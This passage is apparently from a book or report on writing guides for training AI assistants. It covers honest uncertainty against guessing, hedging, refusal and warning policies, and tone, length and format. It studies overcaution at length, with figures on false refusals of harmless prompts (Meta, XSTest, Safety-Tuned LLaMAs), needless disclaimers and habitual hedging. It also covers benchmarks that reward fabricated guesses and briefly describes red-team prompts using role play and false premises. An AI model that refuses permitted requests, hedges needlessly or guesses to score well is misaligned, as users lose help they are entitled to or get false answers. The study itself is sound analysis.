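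Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to sort their data by what the model already knew. Zhang and colleagues found a test that takes less compute and needs no answer key. They asked each question ten times and marked the half with the least consistent replies as unsure. This matched or beat their original method in 8 of 12 comparisons. The labels also need updating when the base model changes, because an "I don't know" that was honest for one model teaches a successor that has learned the fact to say it doesn't know.

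### How much an honest "I don't know" is worth

Schulman proposed that demonstrations include answers that express uncertainty, challenge a premise or admit an error, so that the model learns how to do these things. Reinforcement learning would then teach it when to do them, since a reward can depend on whether the answer was right.

He also saw a weakness in the method OpenAI was using, because a reward model trained on rankings gives no effective signal of how much better one answer is than another. LAION's order for rankers has the same limit. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a false one 0 and an honest "I don't know" some value $v$ in between. An assistant with a probability $p$ of being right expects $p$ from answering and $v$ from declining, so it does best to answer when

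$$p > v$$

If $v$ is 0.1, the assistant should guess even when it is only 15% sure, but if $v$ is 0.8, it should decline a question it has a 75% chance of getting right. Both values are consistent with LAION's order, so the order alone doesn't determine how cautious the assistant should be.

The same calculation applies to the two models that Gekhman and colleagues stopped early. The one trained on the original answers scores 43.0 and the one trained to decline scores $36.3 + 41.3v$, so the second is better if $v$ is more than about 0.16. Most users would probably value an honest "I don't know" at more than that, at least where a false answer would do them some harm.

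Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, that the tests developers care about most give no credit for admitting ignorance. If a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing always does at least as well as declining. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide suggested that "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer containing fabrications.

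They propose stating the required confidence in each question. The assistant should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and it loses $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake, gains 1 for a correct answer and gets 0 for "I don't know". The expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. The threshold $t$ does the same job as $v$, but the person taking the test now knows what it is.

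Kalai and colleagues put some of the blame for false statements on the training that comes before demonstrations. They argue that a base model makes false statements even if every document it learned from was accurate, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for one researcher's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

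A good guide can therefore reduce fabrication but not eliminate it, and later decisions can undo its effect. A developer who picks between the two early-stopped models by accuracy alone will choose the one that scores 43.0% over the one at 36.3%, although it makes about two and a half times as many false statements. Kalai and colleagues support this with a proof and a survey of benchmarks. They did not train a model under the new scoring, so how much it would help in practice is untested. Their scheme also suits questions with one answer better than long replies, where an assistant may be certain of most sentences but doubtful about a couple.

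### How a rule about humility produced hedging

InstructGPT shows the opposite failure, which is hedging too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. It then listed factors such as the density of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin, and offered several possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues comment that the pumpkin would probably just explode.

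The researchers suspected that this hedging came partly from their own instructions, which told labelers to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit the limits of one's knowledge. Labelers may have tended to prefer outputs that hedged, and the reward model would have learned that preference. The researchers report no experiment in which they removed the instruction.

They attribute the effect to rankings rather than demonstrations. This is plausible, because most demonstrations were too short to include a list of unpredictable factors. Reinforcement learning can also amplify a mild preference that supervised fine-tuning would only copy.

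Suppose a model trained on demonstrations hedges 20% of its answers, and judges prefer the hedged version of an otherwise equal answer 60% of the time. In the formula OpenAI used for its reward model, that preference is a difference in reward of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. OpenAI subtracted a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the model trained on demonstrations. The hedging rate that maximizes the result is

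$$\frac{0.2\,e^{0.41/\beta}}{0.2\,e^{0.41/\beta} + 0.8}$$

If we assume $\beta = 0.1$, this is about 94%. Real training stops short of the maximum, but a slight preference among the judges can still become a habit that appears in most answers.

Judges told to reward humility can easily end up rewarding phrases that only sound humble. A sentence such as "there are many factors" is almost never false, and a judge who doesn't know the answer can't tell whether the caution is justified.

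InstructGPT also hedged when it should have rejected a false premise. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer and described several theories. OpenAI's judges were supposed to mark down this kind of response. But Ouyang and colleagues suspected that few training prompts contained false premises, so the model had little chance to learn the rule, however clearly the instructions stated it. They believed that deliberately collecting prompts that triggered both faults would reduce them considerably.

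A guide can narrow the humility rule by asking writers and judges to look for the specific doubt. "The pumpkin would almost certainly burst" expresses all the uncertainty the question needs. In the bridge example, "1932 or 1933, as newspapers disagree" is better than "it is difficult to say exactly when the bridge opened" because it states what is in doubt and why.

The developer also needs to measure evasion and falsehood separately. Human raters of InstructGPT's answers to TruthfulQA judged whether each answer was true and whether it was also informative, because a model that always declines to answer never says anything false. When the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were uncertain, InstructGPT tended to give true but uninformative answers, and GPT-3 was worse at declining. To test a new guide, the developer could ask a mix of questions that have a clear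 answer, questions that have none and questions about facts the base model lacks, then count the hedges in each group. If a revision raises all three counts equally, the model has learned to hedge more in general and is no better at recognizing what it doesn't know.

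## Instructions on refusals and warnings

Writers need instructions on which requests to decline, which answers need a warning and what the warning should contain. OpenAI, OpenAssistant and Meta gave very different instructions, and Databricks' briefs for Dolly had no rules on refusals or warnings.

### Three policies

OpenAI left refusals out of InstructGPT's training because it worried about unnecessary refusals and thought the right limits would vary by application. Ouyang and colleagues still had contractors make some safety judgments when they rated outputs. Contractors marked whether each output gave harmful advice, whether it failed to discourage harms such as terrorism and self-harm, and whether it expressed a moral judgment. The last label suggests that the researchers were also looking for lecturing.

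OpenAssistant drew on informed consent, the principle that patients should understand a treatment's risks before they agree to it. Kilcher and colleagues did not want the assistant to turn down whole categories of request. They wanted it to point out dangers and its own weaknesses, and to decline only what was illegal or highly inappropriate. LAION turned this into rules for the volunteers who wrote replies:

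| Subject | What LAION told volunteers |
|---|---|
| High-risk topics such as medicine, law and chemistry | Warn of the dangers. Tell users that a language model can be wrong and that they should not act on the reply without a professional's opinion. |
| Illegal text | Write nothing that breaks the law of Germany, the UK, the US or your own country. |
| Violence, child abuse and violations of other people's rights | Write nothing that encourages them. |
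| Self-harm | Withhold information that could help with it if you have a plausible suspicion that the user intends it. |
| Personal data | Give out no private information about third parties. Ask users only for relevant details that can't identify them, and accept it if they decline. |

The self-harm and personal-data rules are the easiest to apply because each specifies the relevant condition. The rule on illegal text is harder to apply because few volunteers know which texts are illegal in three countries besides their own.

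LAION also told the people who wrote prompts not to make requests that the assistant could only refuse, and not to try to trick it into breaking its rules. It told rankers to mark down replies without adequate warnings. The dataset should therefore contain many warnings and few refusals. Kilcher and colleagues report that the models they trained on this data followed the guidelines very consistently, and point out that a developer can still add separate filters when people use the model.

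Meta asked Llama 2's annotators to write prompts that might provoke an unsafe answer, and then to write a safe answer to each. The prompts covered criminal activity such as human trafficking, hateful or harmful activity, and "unqualified advice", which included medical, financial and legal advice. Annotators also varied the method of attack, for instance by using role play, misspellings or a false premise. In all three categories, the answer had to address any immediate safety concern, then explain the risks, then give additional information if possible. Answers could not promote or enable crime, dangerous behaviour or abuse, or contain sexually explicit material.

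### One medical question under each guide

Suppose a user asks, "Can I take ibuprofen and paracetamol together?" The answers below are invented. The InstructGPT answer is reconstructed from OpenAI's priorities in training, which put helpfulness first, and from the short length of InstructGPT's demonstrations.

- **InstructGPT:** "Yes. Most adults can take both, at the normal dose of each."
- **OpenAssistant:** "Yes, most adults can take both, at the normal dose of each. Many cold remedies already contain paracetamol, so check the labels, because too much can damage your liver. Ibuprofen is unsuitable for some people, including those with stomach ulcers. I am a language model and can make mistakes, so please ask a pharmacist or doctor before you take anything."
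- **Llama 2:** "If you have already taken more than the packet allows, get medical help now, even if you feel well. Too much paracetamol can damage your liver, and ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding. I am not a medical professional, so ask a pharmacist if you have a health condition or take other medicines. Most adults can take both, at the normal dose of each."

All three answers contain the same fact. It takes 12 words in the InstructGPT answer and comes after 52 words in the Llama 2 answer.

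A model trained on many answers like the InstructGPT one learns to treat a medical question like any other. That suits this question. If the pair of medicines were riskier, a well-informed writer would mention the danger, because an answer without it would not be helpful. But nothing in the order of priorities prompts a less informed writer to check for danger.

The OpenAssistant answer has two kinds of warning. The advice about cold remedies applies to this question and could prevent an overdose. The last sentence, about consulting a doctor, would fit any question about medicine and, with small changes, any question about law or chemistry. Because nearly the same sentence follows so many different prompts, the assistant will learn it thoroughly in fine-tuning and will probably add it whether the risk is grave or trivial. Hardly anyone consults a doctor before taking paracetamol, so users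 are likely to learn to skip the sentence, even when it matters.

The Llama 2 answer shows the effects of fixing the order in a guide. Meta asked for the safety concern only where it applied, and nothing in this question suggests an overdose, so a strict writer would leave out the first sentence, though a nervous one would keep it. The greater problem is that the actual answer comes in the last step, which Meta asked for only "if possible". A writer short of time or confidence could stop after the risks and still follow the guide, and the model would learn to respond to an ordinary question with a list of dangers.

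Meta's evaluation of the finished model also encouraged disclaimers. Llama 2 broke the safety rules more often on unqualified advice than on the other two kinds of risk, and Meta says this was partly because some answers lacked a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional". If a missing disclaimer counts as a violation, it is safest to always include one.

A guide could instead ask writers to name the specific danger and who it affects, and to put this after the answer unless it changes the answer. It could also ask them to recommend a professional only when the professional would know something the assistant doesn't.

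### Meta's experiment with more safety data

Meta stopped collecting safety demonstrations after a few thousand because the model's answers had become as good as the annotators'. To test how much safety data a model needs, it then trained six versions of Llama 2, each on about 900,000 helpfulness examples plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a pool of about 100,000 safety examples. The pool was far larger than the set of written demonstrations, so the results are about safety examples in general, not only the annotators' answers.

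As the share of safety data rose, Meta's safety reward model gave much higher scores to answers to risky prompts, while the average helpfulness score on ordinary prompts stayed about the same.

Meta then counted false refusals, meaning refusals of legitimate requests because of irrelevant safety concerns. On its ordinary test prompts, these rose from one (0.006%) to eight (0.05%). Meta also wrote 210 borderline prompts that look dangerous but aren't, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet. False refusals on these rose from 15% to 27%, an increase that a developer testing only ordinary prompts would have almost entirely missed.

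Even the version that refused the fewest borderline prompts refused 15% of them, so the added safety data can't be the only cause. The ordinary demonstrations may also have contributed, because Meta told their writers to put harmlessness first.

Meta's published examples show how the model's responses changed as it was trained on more safety data. When asked for "spicy" jokes for a comedy roast, the versions with up to 10% of the safety data wrote them, and the 1% and 10% versions added a reminder that they were only jokes. The 25% version declined and then offered milder jokes, while the 50% and 100% versions gave advice on humour and no jokes. Another prompt asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. With half the safety data, the response scored 0.81 for helpfulness. With all of it, the model replied that discussing such opinions was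 inappropriate in a professional setting, and the score was 0.04. Meta chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it was.

Meta also had the model write safe answers itself. It put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a risky prompt, collected the answer, and fine-tuned the model on that answer without the instruction. For prompts about crime, a longer instruction told the model to first address any immediate danger, then refuse and explain that the request breaks policy, suggest legal alternatives, and finally invite the user to rephrase. The method helped where the model's original answer was poor, but made some good answers worse. One prompt asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are fat and lazy. The model originally explained that the symbol came from a nineteenth-century cartoon,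 but with the safety instruction it criticized the question as a stereotype and left out the history. Meta therefore kept a new answer only if its safety reward model scored it above the original.

### A small share of refusals

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner test of refusal demonstrations in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, because they used only supervised fine-tuning. They took 20,000 general instructions with answers and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals of harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They fine-tuned three base models on each mixture and found similar results for all three.

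Without safety examples, the smaller LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Scores on general tests hardly changed. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the model answered 77.2% correctly with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

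The model with 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of its training data, gave exaggerated safety responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The general tests had not detected this, just as Meta's averages had not.

Models trained to refuse harmful requests phrased only as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", obeyed harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse the same requests phrased as commands, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." A guide for people who write risky prompts should therefore ask for both questions and commands.

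A few hundred refusal examples may have such a large effect because refusals resemble one another. Many open with the same apology, while useful answers to 500 different questions have little text in common. The model can learn the apology quickly, but learning when to use it is harder, and the training set may do little to teach that.

Suppose a training set has 40 prompts with the word "kill". In 36 the user wants to kill a person and the writer refuses, and in 4 the user wants to kill weeds or time and the writer answers. If the model went by the word alone, its best policy would be to refuse 90% of the time. For $n$ prompts of which a share $p$ are refusals, the lowest loss it could then reach on the choice between refusing and answering is

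$$n\left[-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

which here is about 13. Reading the rest of each sentence would remove that loss. Now add 36 more harmless prompts with "kill" in them, all answered normally. The best word-only policy now has a loss of about 53, so the model gains four times as much by learning the difference. A developer who commissions refusals should thus commission ordinary answers to similar-sounding harmless prompts, roughly one for each refusal. LAION's and Meta's instructions to prompt writers included no such pairing.

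### Measuring over-refusal

The 50 harmless prompts came from an early version of *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test of over-refusal. The full version has 250 safe prompts in ten groups of 25. Some use a word with two meanings or a figure of speech, while others mention violence in a video game, ask for a definition, or concern a historical event. It also has 200 unsafe prompts made by slightly changing the safe ones, such as asking how to kill a person instead of a Python process (a running program). These show whether a model scores well on the safe prompts only because it agrees to everything.

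Two people labelled every response as compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, which includes refusing and then answering anyway. They agreed on at least 93.8% of prompts for every model. These are the results on the safe prompts:

| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with Meta's original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 without it | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% |
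| Mistral 7B with a safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% |

A system prompt is an instruction that the developer places before every conversation. Removing Meta's system prompt cut Llama 2's full refusals by almost two-thirds, with no change in training. Meta stopped recommending the prompt after Röttger and colleagues published an early draft of their results. It makes sense to rule out the system prompt before blaming a writers' guide for an assistant's refusals.

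The remaining refusals are more plausibly due to training. Without the system prompt, Llama 2 fully or partly refused 29.6% of the safe prompts, close to the 27% that Meta measured on its own borderline set for a model trained on all its safety data. The prompts and the exact models differ, so the similarity may be partly coincidence.

Mistral 7B has the best score in the table, but it complied with even the most unsafe prompts. GPT-4 refused all but one of those. It also fully refused 16 safe prompts, 13 of which were requests for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Llama 2 with its system prompt declined to say where Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had his office. LAION's rule would have handled that question correctly, since the rule protects only information that isn't public.

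In their test, Röttger and colleagues count any direct attempt to answer as compliance, so an answer full of needless warnings probably passes. A developer who wants to know whether a new rule on warnings produces too many of them therefore needs to count warnings on harmless prompts separately. Röttger and colleagues also count a reply that only suggests an alternative as a full refusal, as when a user wants to smash a piñata and the model proposes decorating it.

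### Judging the answer as well as the request

The models in that table date from 2023. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) provide later evidence on OpenAI's models in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, using OpenAI's own test prompts. They argue that training a model to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable makes it sensitive to wording. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two questions seeking the same information about the battery circuit for setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the one phrased as a technical exercise and refused the one that opened with "Tell me how to light".

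Their alternative, safe completion, trains the model to give as much help as the safety rules allow. It has three kinds of response: a direct answer to a harmless request, general guidance without practical detail where a full answer would be risky, and a refusal with a brief reason and an alternative. A model writes the example answers, as in deliberative alignment, and the main change comes in reinforcement learning. There, one model scores each answer's safety $s$ and another its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

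$$r = h \times s$$

The helpfulness score also credits indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a useful alternative. Here is how some answers to a question about how car thieves operate might score (the figures are invented):

| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "Sorry, I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Overview of common methods and how to guard against them | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
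| The same overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The bare refusal scores little higher than the dangerous answer, so the model has an incentive to offer something useful. But the answer in the last row, with its extra detail, scores higher than the overview that breaks no rule. Because the score is a product, a large gain in helpfulness can outweigh a small violation, as it could under the exception in InstructGPT's instructions for judges. The overview would score higher only if the scoring model rated the more detailed answer below about 0.78 for safety.

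The rules for writers of such answers also change. OpenAI's earlier policy on crime had the model refuse any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or closely resembled such a request. Under the new policy, refusal depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model may give a broad overview of well-known car theft methods but may not help a thief troubleshoot. The question about ibuprofen and paracetamol gets a direct answer under this standard. A stock disclaimer adds nothing to a safety score that is already 1, and may lower the helpfulness score if it gets in the way of the answer.

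If a user states a clear intention to do harm, such as wanting to blow up a particular building, OpenAI has the model politely decline even if the information would otherwise be allowed. LAION's self-harm rule worked the same way.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion by comparing two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had a reasoning model grade four answers to each. Safe completion made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same for harmless and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and ambiguous requests, and by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious ones.

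Part of that last gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 and safety advice 2, so a refusal with an explanation scores higher by definition. A separate test with human reviewers is therefore more persuasive. Three to five reviewers compared answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's more helpful in 30%.

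GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, also did better than o3. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe completions may not explain the whole difference. All these tests are OpenAI's own, and they suggest that newer models refuse less bluntly. The results can't be compared directly with the XSTest figures, because an answer that offers a good alternative can score 3 out of 4 on OpenAI's scale and still count as a refusal on XSTest.

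In the February 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI reserves refusal for "specific categories that require refusal or extra caution". It also tells the assistant not to let a user argue it out of a higher rule, for instance by claiming that thousands of people will die otherwise. Meta's annotators had used similar manipulation in their risky prompts. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has set up a library assistant to print any book in full. When a user asks for the text of a children's story, the approved reply is "Sorry, I can't help with that." That reply would get the lowest helpfulness score on the scale Yuan and colleagues published six months later. The refusal is correct, but a writer following their method would have added a reason or offered a summary.

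*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a method that steers a model's refusals towards an explanation and a constructive alternative without changing when the model refuses. A developer can divide a guide for human writers in the same way, with one set of examples on when to decline and another on what to include after declining. Reviewers can then send back a correct refusal that offered nothing else, without suggesting that refusing was the mistake.

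## Instructions on tone, opinions, length and format

Most requests carry no risk, and for these the guide mainly affects the assistant's manner: how friendly it sounds, whether it takes sides, how much it writes and how it formats the text. LAION gave OpenAssistant's volunteers rules on all four, and OpenAI gave InstructGPT's judges a few. Neither gave much guidance on word choice, which later became the subject of a dispute over whose English ChatGPT had learned.

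### Tone

LAION told its volunteer reply writers to stay polite and respectful even when the user was not. They had to sound friendly and approachable unless the user asked for something else, keep the assistant's style and tone consistent, and explain specialized terms unless the conversation suggested the user already knew them.

The rule about rude users needs demonstrations because people on the web often answer insults with insults, so a base model is likely to do the same. LAION told the volunteers who wrote prompts to vary their politeness, which gave the other volunteers some less polite prompts to practise answering.

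A volunteer could match the earlier replies in a conversation but couldn't see how thousands of other people interpreted a general rule to be "friendly". One might add a compliment and an exclamation mark, while another might just use short words. Narrower rules, such as "don't praise the question", work better because writers who never meet will follow them in the same way.

LAION also had labellers rate messages on scales from rude to polite and from serious to humorous. It set no target for humour, but a developer could use the ratings to leave out joking replies, or to select them for training a funnier assistant.

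OpenAI left InstructGPT's tone largely to its customers. Judges marked whether an output was inappropriate for a customer assistant, but customers often described the character they wanted. Ouyang and colleagues give example prompts for an assistant that is "helpful, creative, clever, and very friendly" and for an enlightened Buddha whose every response is full of wisdom and love. As with the Marv prompt, the customer's description determines the tone, so such demonstrations do little to shape the model's default tone.

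### Opinions

When a user asked the assistant's "default persona" for an opinion, LAION required volunteers to present at least two common viewpoints without expressing them as the assistant's own. If the user insisted, volunteers had to explain that by default the assistant has no personal opinions and can only try to emulate other people's.

Suppose a user asks, "Do you think schools should make pupils wear a uniform?" These answers are invented:

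- **Under LAION's rule:** "People disagree about this. Supporters say that uniforms make differences in family income less visible and prevent arguments about clothes. Opponents say that they are an extra expense and that children should be free to choose what they wear."
- **Under a guide that permits opinions:** "I'd say no, unless the school can keep the cost down. Uniforms do hide some differences in income, but the families with the least money feel the expense most, and a simple dress code prevents most of the arguments. If your school gives uniforms away, I'd lean towards yes."

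The LAION answer suits a student who wants an overview, but it is less useful to a school governor who has heard both sides and has to vote tonight. The other answer gives the governor a recommendation and the condition that would change it. But an assistant repeats its view to everyone who asks, so a slight bias in one writer's demonstration could reach far more people than the writer would. Fine-tuning may also teach the model to take sides on subjects that no demonstration covers.

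A writer who presents two viewpoints can still be biased in which two they choose, how well they argue each and which they put last. LAION's rule against hiding facts addresses some of this bias. A reviewer can check for the rest by asking whether supporters of each side would accept the sentence about their view as fair.

The two-viewpoint rule also needs a limit. A guide could apply it only to questions of value or taste. If someone asks the assistant's opinion on whether the moon landings were faked, one of the two common viewpoints is false. LAION's rules on accuracy should take priority in that case, but volunteers have to work that out themselves.

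LAION's list of things to avoid makes the rule less clear. It forbids opinions "unless they are specifically requested", and a user who asks for the assistant's opinion has specifically requested one. LAION probably meant the exception for requests such as a persuasive essay or a character with strong views, but a volunteer who relied on this list could still reasonably answer "I'd say no".

The sentence about having no opinions is a factual claim about the model that volunteers had no way to check. A fine-tuned model will learn to repeat it even if its other answers consistently favour one side. "I've been set up not to take sides on this" would be easier to defend, because it describes the developer's decision.

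Requests for opinions were common enough to need a rule. Contractors marked 8.6% of InstructGPT's training prompts with demonstrations as requesting opinionated content, though only 0.3% as requesting a moral judgement. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers record whether an output expressed an opinion, but the published instructions have no rule on whether it should. Databricks gave its employees no rule on opinions either.

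OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec gives politics as an example of a subject that needs a default, because the model must reconcile "a neutral political stance" with helping the user freely explore ideas. OpenAI prefers to make such defaults guidelines, which context can override, so a student rehearsing for a debate on uniforms could get a one-sided speech, while someone who simply asks about uniforms would get both sides. A writer following such a guide has to decide which the user wants before writing.

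### The length rules and the demonstrations

LAION told writers to be concise but include relevant further details, which left a lot open to interpretation. It gave rankers clearer instructions, telling them not to rank replies by length but to mark down a reply if unnecessary details made up a large part of it and obscured the information the user wanted.

OpenAI told InstructGPT's judges to prefer outputs that were not overly long or rambling and did not repeat information from the question. Its warning against assuming context also affects length, because invented details make an answer longer and the user has to find and delete them.

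These instructions were for judging outputs, but Ouyang and colleagues also published the lengths of the demonstrations, in tokens. The counts include a small validation set.

| Source of the prompt | Demonstrations | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 12,845 | 9 | 18 | 41 | 38 |
| Customers | 1,533 | 15 | 39 | 88 | 88 |

In both rows the mean is more than twice the median because a few answers were very long, the longest having 2,048 tokens. For example, seven answers of 5, 9, 12, 18, 25, 41 and 156 tokens have a median of 18 and a mean of 38, and the longest contains 59% of the text. About three-quarters of the demonstrations for customers' prompts were no longer than the mean.

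The training loss has a term for every token, so a long answer counts for more than a short one. Answers to customers' prompts were 11% of the demonstrations but about 22% of the tokens.

The contractors' answers were short largely because OpenAI built many of the early training items by sampling different sets of worked examples for the same instruction. Suppose a contractor wrote "Decide whether this film review is positive or negative" and supplied six reviews with answers. If each item showed three of the reviews with their answers and asked about a fourth, the number of possible items would be

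$$6 \times \binom{5}{3} = 60$$

and every one would have a one-word demonstration.

A few-shot prompt contains worked examples that show what an answer looks like. If the examples label each review with one word, such as "positive", a writer who adds an explanation gets the task wrong, though a whole sentence might have been reasonable if someone had simply asked about the review. The examples also made the prompts long. The median contractor prompt had 324 tokens, compared with 67 for the median customer prompt.

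These demonstrations gave little guidance on how long a story or an email should be, although customers often asked for text of that kind. In the prompts used for rankings, 45.6% of the requests were for generating text and only 3.5% were for classification. It therefore makes more sense for developers to set a length for each kind of task, with an example, than to base the length of an assistant's answers on the median of a dataset like this one.

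InstructGPT's long answers more likely came from the rankings than from demonstrations this short. A 2023 study by Singhal and others, cited in *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024), found a strong correlation between an answer's length and its reward during reinforcement learning.

### Training on the longest answers

Zhao and colleagues tested how answer length affects supervised fine-tuning. From Alpaca, a public dataset of about 52,000 instructions with answers from an OpenAI model, they kept only the 1,000 items with the longest answers. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on those items and compared the result with versions trained on other data, including LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that other researchers had chosen from web forums or written themselves in a uniform style.

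GPT-4 judged two models' answers to 1,030 new instructions. It preferred the model trained on the longest Alpaca answers 46.3% of the time and the LIMA model 28.3% of the time, and called the rest ties. This was surprising because the Alpaca answers were selected by length, without regard to content. Most of the 1,000 longest answers had also received a middling 3.5 out of 5 from another model that graded quality.

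The models also took a public test, AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a model judges answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo:

| Training data | Win rate | Average length of the model's answers (all of Alpaca = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 2.74% | 1 |
| LIMA | 2.74% | 2.3 |
| Longest 1,000 in Alpaca | 3.16% | 3.1 |
| The same 1,000, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 6.00% | 3.0 |

One objection is that models used as judges tend to favour longer answers. Zhao and colleagues ran several checks for this. They raised the limit on how much their best model could write, and its answers grew by more than a third while its win rate fell slightly. They also prevented two of the competing models from ending an answer before 150 tokens, and the judges still preferred the model trained on long answers. This check is weak, because a model forced to continue after it would have stopped will probably pad its answer.

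A better check used prompts to make the answers similar in length. Zhao and colleagues asked the model trained on all of Alpaca for several paragraphs, and its answers then averaged 197 tokens, against 184 for the model trained on the longest answers. The judges still preferred the model trained on the longest answers, and so did human evaluators, who chose it in 71.0% of 425 comparisons between the two. The researchers told these evaluators to disregard length, but they may not have managed to. The evaluators also did not compare the model with LIMA's.

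Zhao and colleagues' checks make it unlikely that the judges' bias toward length alone explains the results, though the researchers consider the checks conclusive evidence that it doesn't explain them. Choosing the longest answers also changes the mix of tasks. A five-day itinerary takes more words than the classification of a tweet, so the 1,000 longest items probably contain many more itineraries and explanations. The model may have benefited from practising these tasks rather than from longer answers. The study didn't compare short and long answers to the same prompts.

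The results therefore don't support telling a writer to turn 40 words into 200. They better support commissioning prompts that need a full answer, which were mostly missing from InstructGPT's early demonstrations. The table also shows that rewriting the answers nearly doubled the win rate while the model's answers stayed about the same length. GPT-3.5 rewrote the answers under instructions to improve each one while preserving its content, for instance by adjusting the level of detail or adding bullet points. Some of the gain may come from a judge's preference for bullet points, which is as much of a problem as a preference for longer answers.

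### Format

LAION told volunteers to break longer replies into paragraphs and to use Markdown, a notation that websites convert into lists, tables and blocks of code. Volunteers also had to name the programming language of any code so that the site could colour it correctly.

LAION told rankers to mark down replies that were hard to read because they lacked formatting, but it had no rule against too much formatting. Its instructions might therefore favour a text with four bold headings over the same text as a plain paragraph. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) cites research in which subtle differences in people's preferences about features such as boldface and emoji led to substantial differences in a model's behaviour. A guide could balance the rule with a line such as "Use a list only for items a reader will want to compare or follow in order."

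Markdown also displays properly in only some of the places where an answer may appear. On a chat site it produces a tidy table, but in a plain-text email it leaves stray asterisks and vertical bars. OpenAI dealt with a similar problem by using an "interactive" setting to tell the assistant whether a person would read the output.

Users often specify part of the format. Of the training prompts that had demonstrations, contractors marked 25.6% as containing explicit constraints other than safety ones. Ouyang and colleagues give "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less" as an example of a constraint, and their judges found that InstructGPT followed such constraints more often than GPT-3 did. A guide should therefore tell writers to follow the user's constraints first and use the house format for anything the user hasn't specified.

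### The dispute over "delve"

ChatGPT uses some words, such as "delve" and "intricate", far more often than people do. *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* (Hern, 2024), a *Guardian* column, attributes this to the workers who trained the system. Hern wrote that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or America, and that workers supplied examples in this style until the system wrote "slightly like an African". If this is right, writers' regional English becomes part of the default persona without any instruction to that effect.

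*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) counted words in 26.7 million abstracts of mostly biomedical papers. "Delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. The paper identified 21 words whose use had risen sharply with no obvious explanation and that ChatGPT used more than scientists did.

They then looked for these words in the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from different varieties of the language, and found no evidence that any variety favoured them. But most of the corpus's samples contain only about a million words. In the 2020 abstracts, "delve" in all its forms appeared about once per million words. If a variety used it three times as often, a sample of a million words would still contain one use or none about 20% of the time. The test is more informative for words on the list that are used more often.

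Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, checked a much larger collection of news articles. The phrase "delve into" was most frequent in several Asian varieties, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while Nigeria and Ghana were not among the top users. Ugwuanyi concludes that corpus evidence does not support Hern's claim. The finding undermines the idea that "delve" is distinctively Nigerian. But Hern compared Nigeria with England and the United States, and Nigeria could use the word more than either country without being among the top users. The collection also consists of news rather than business English.

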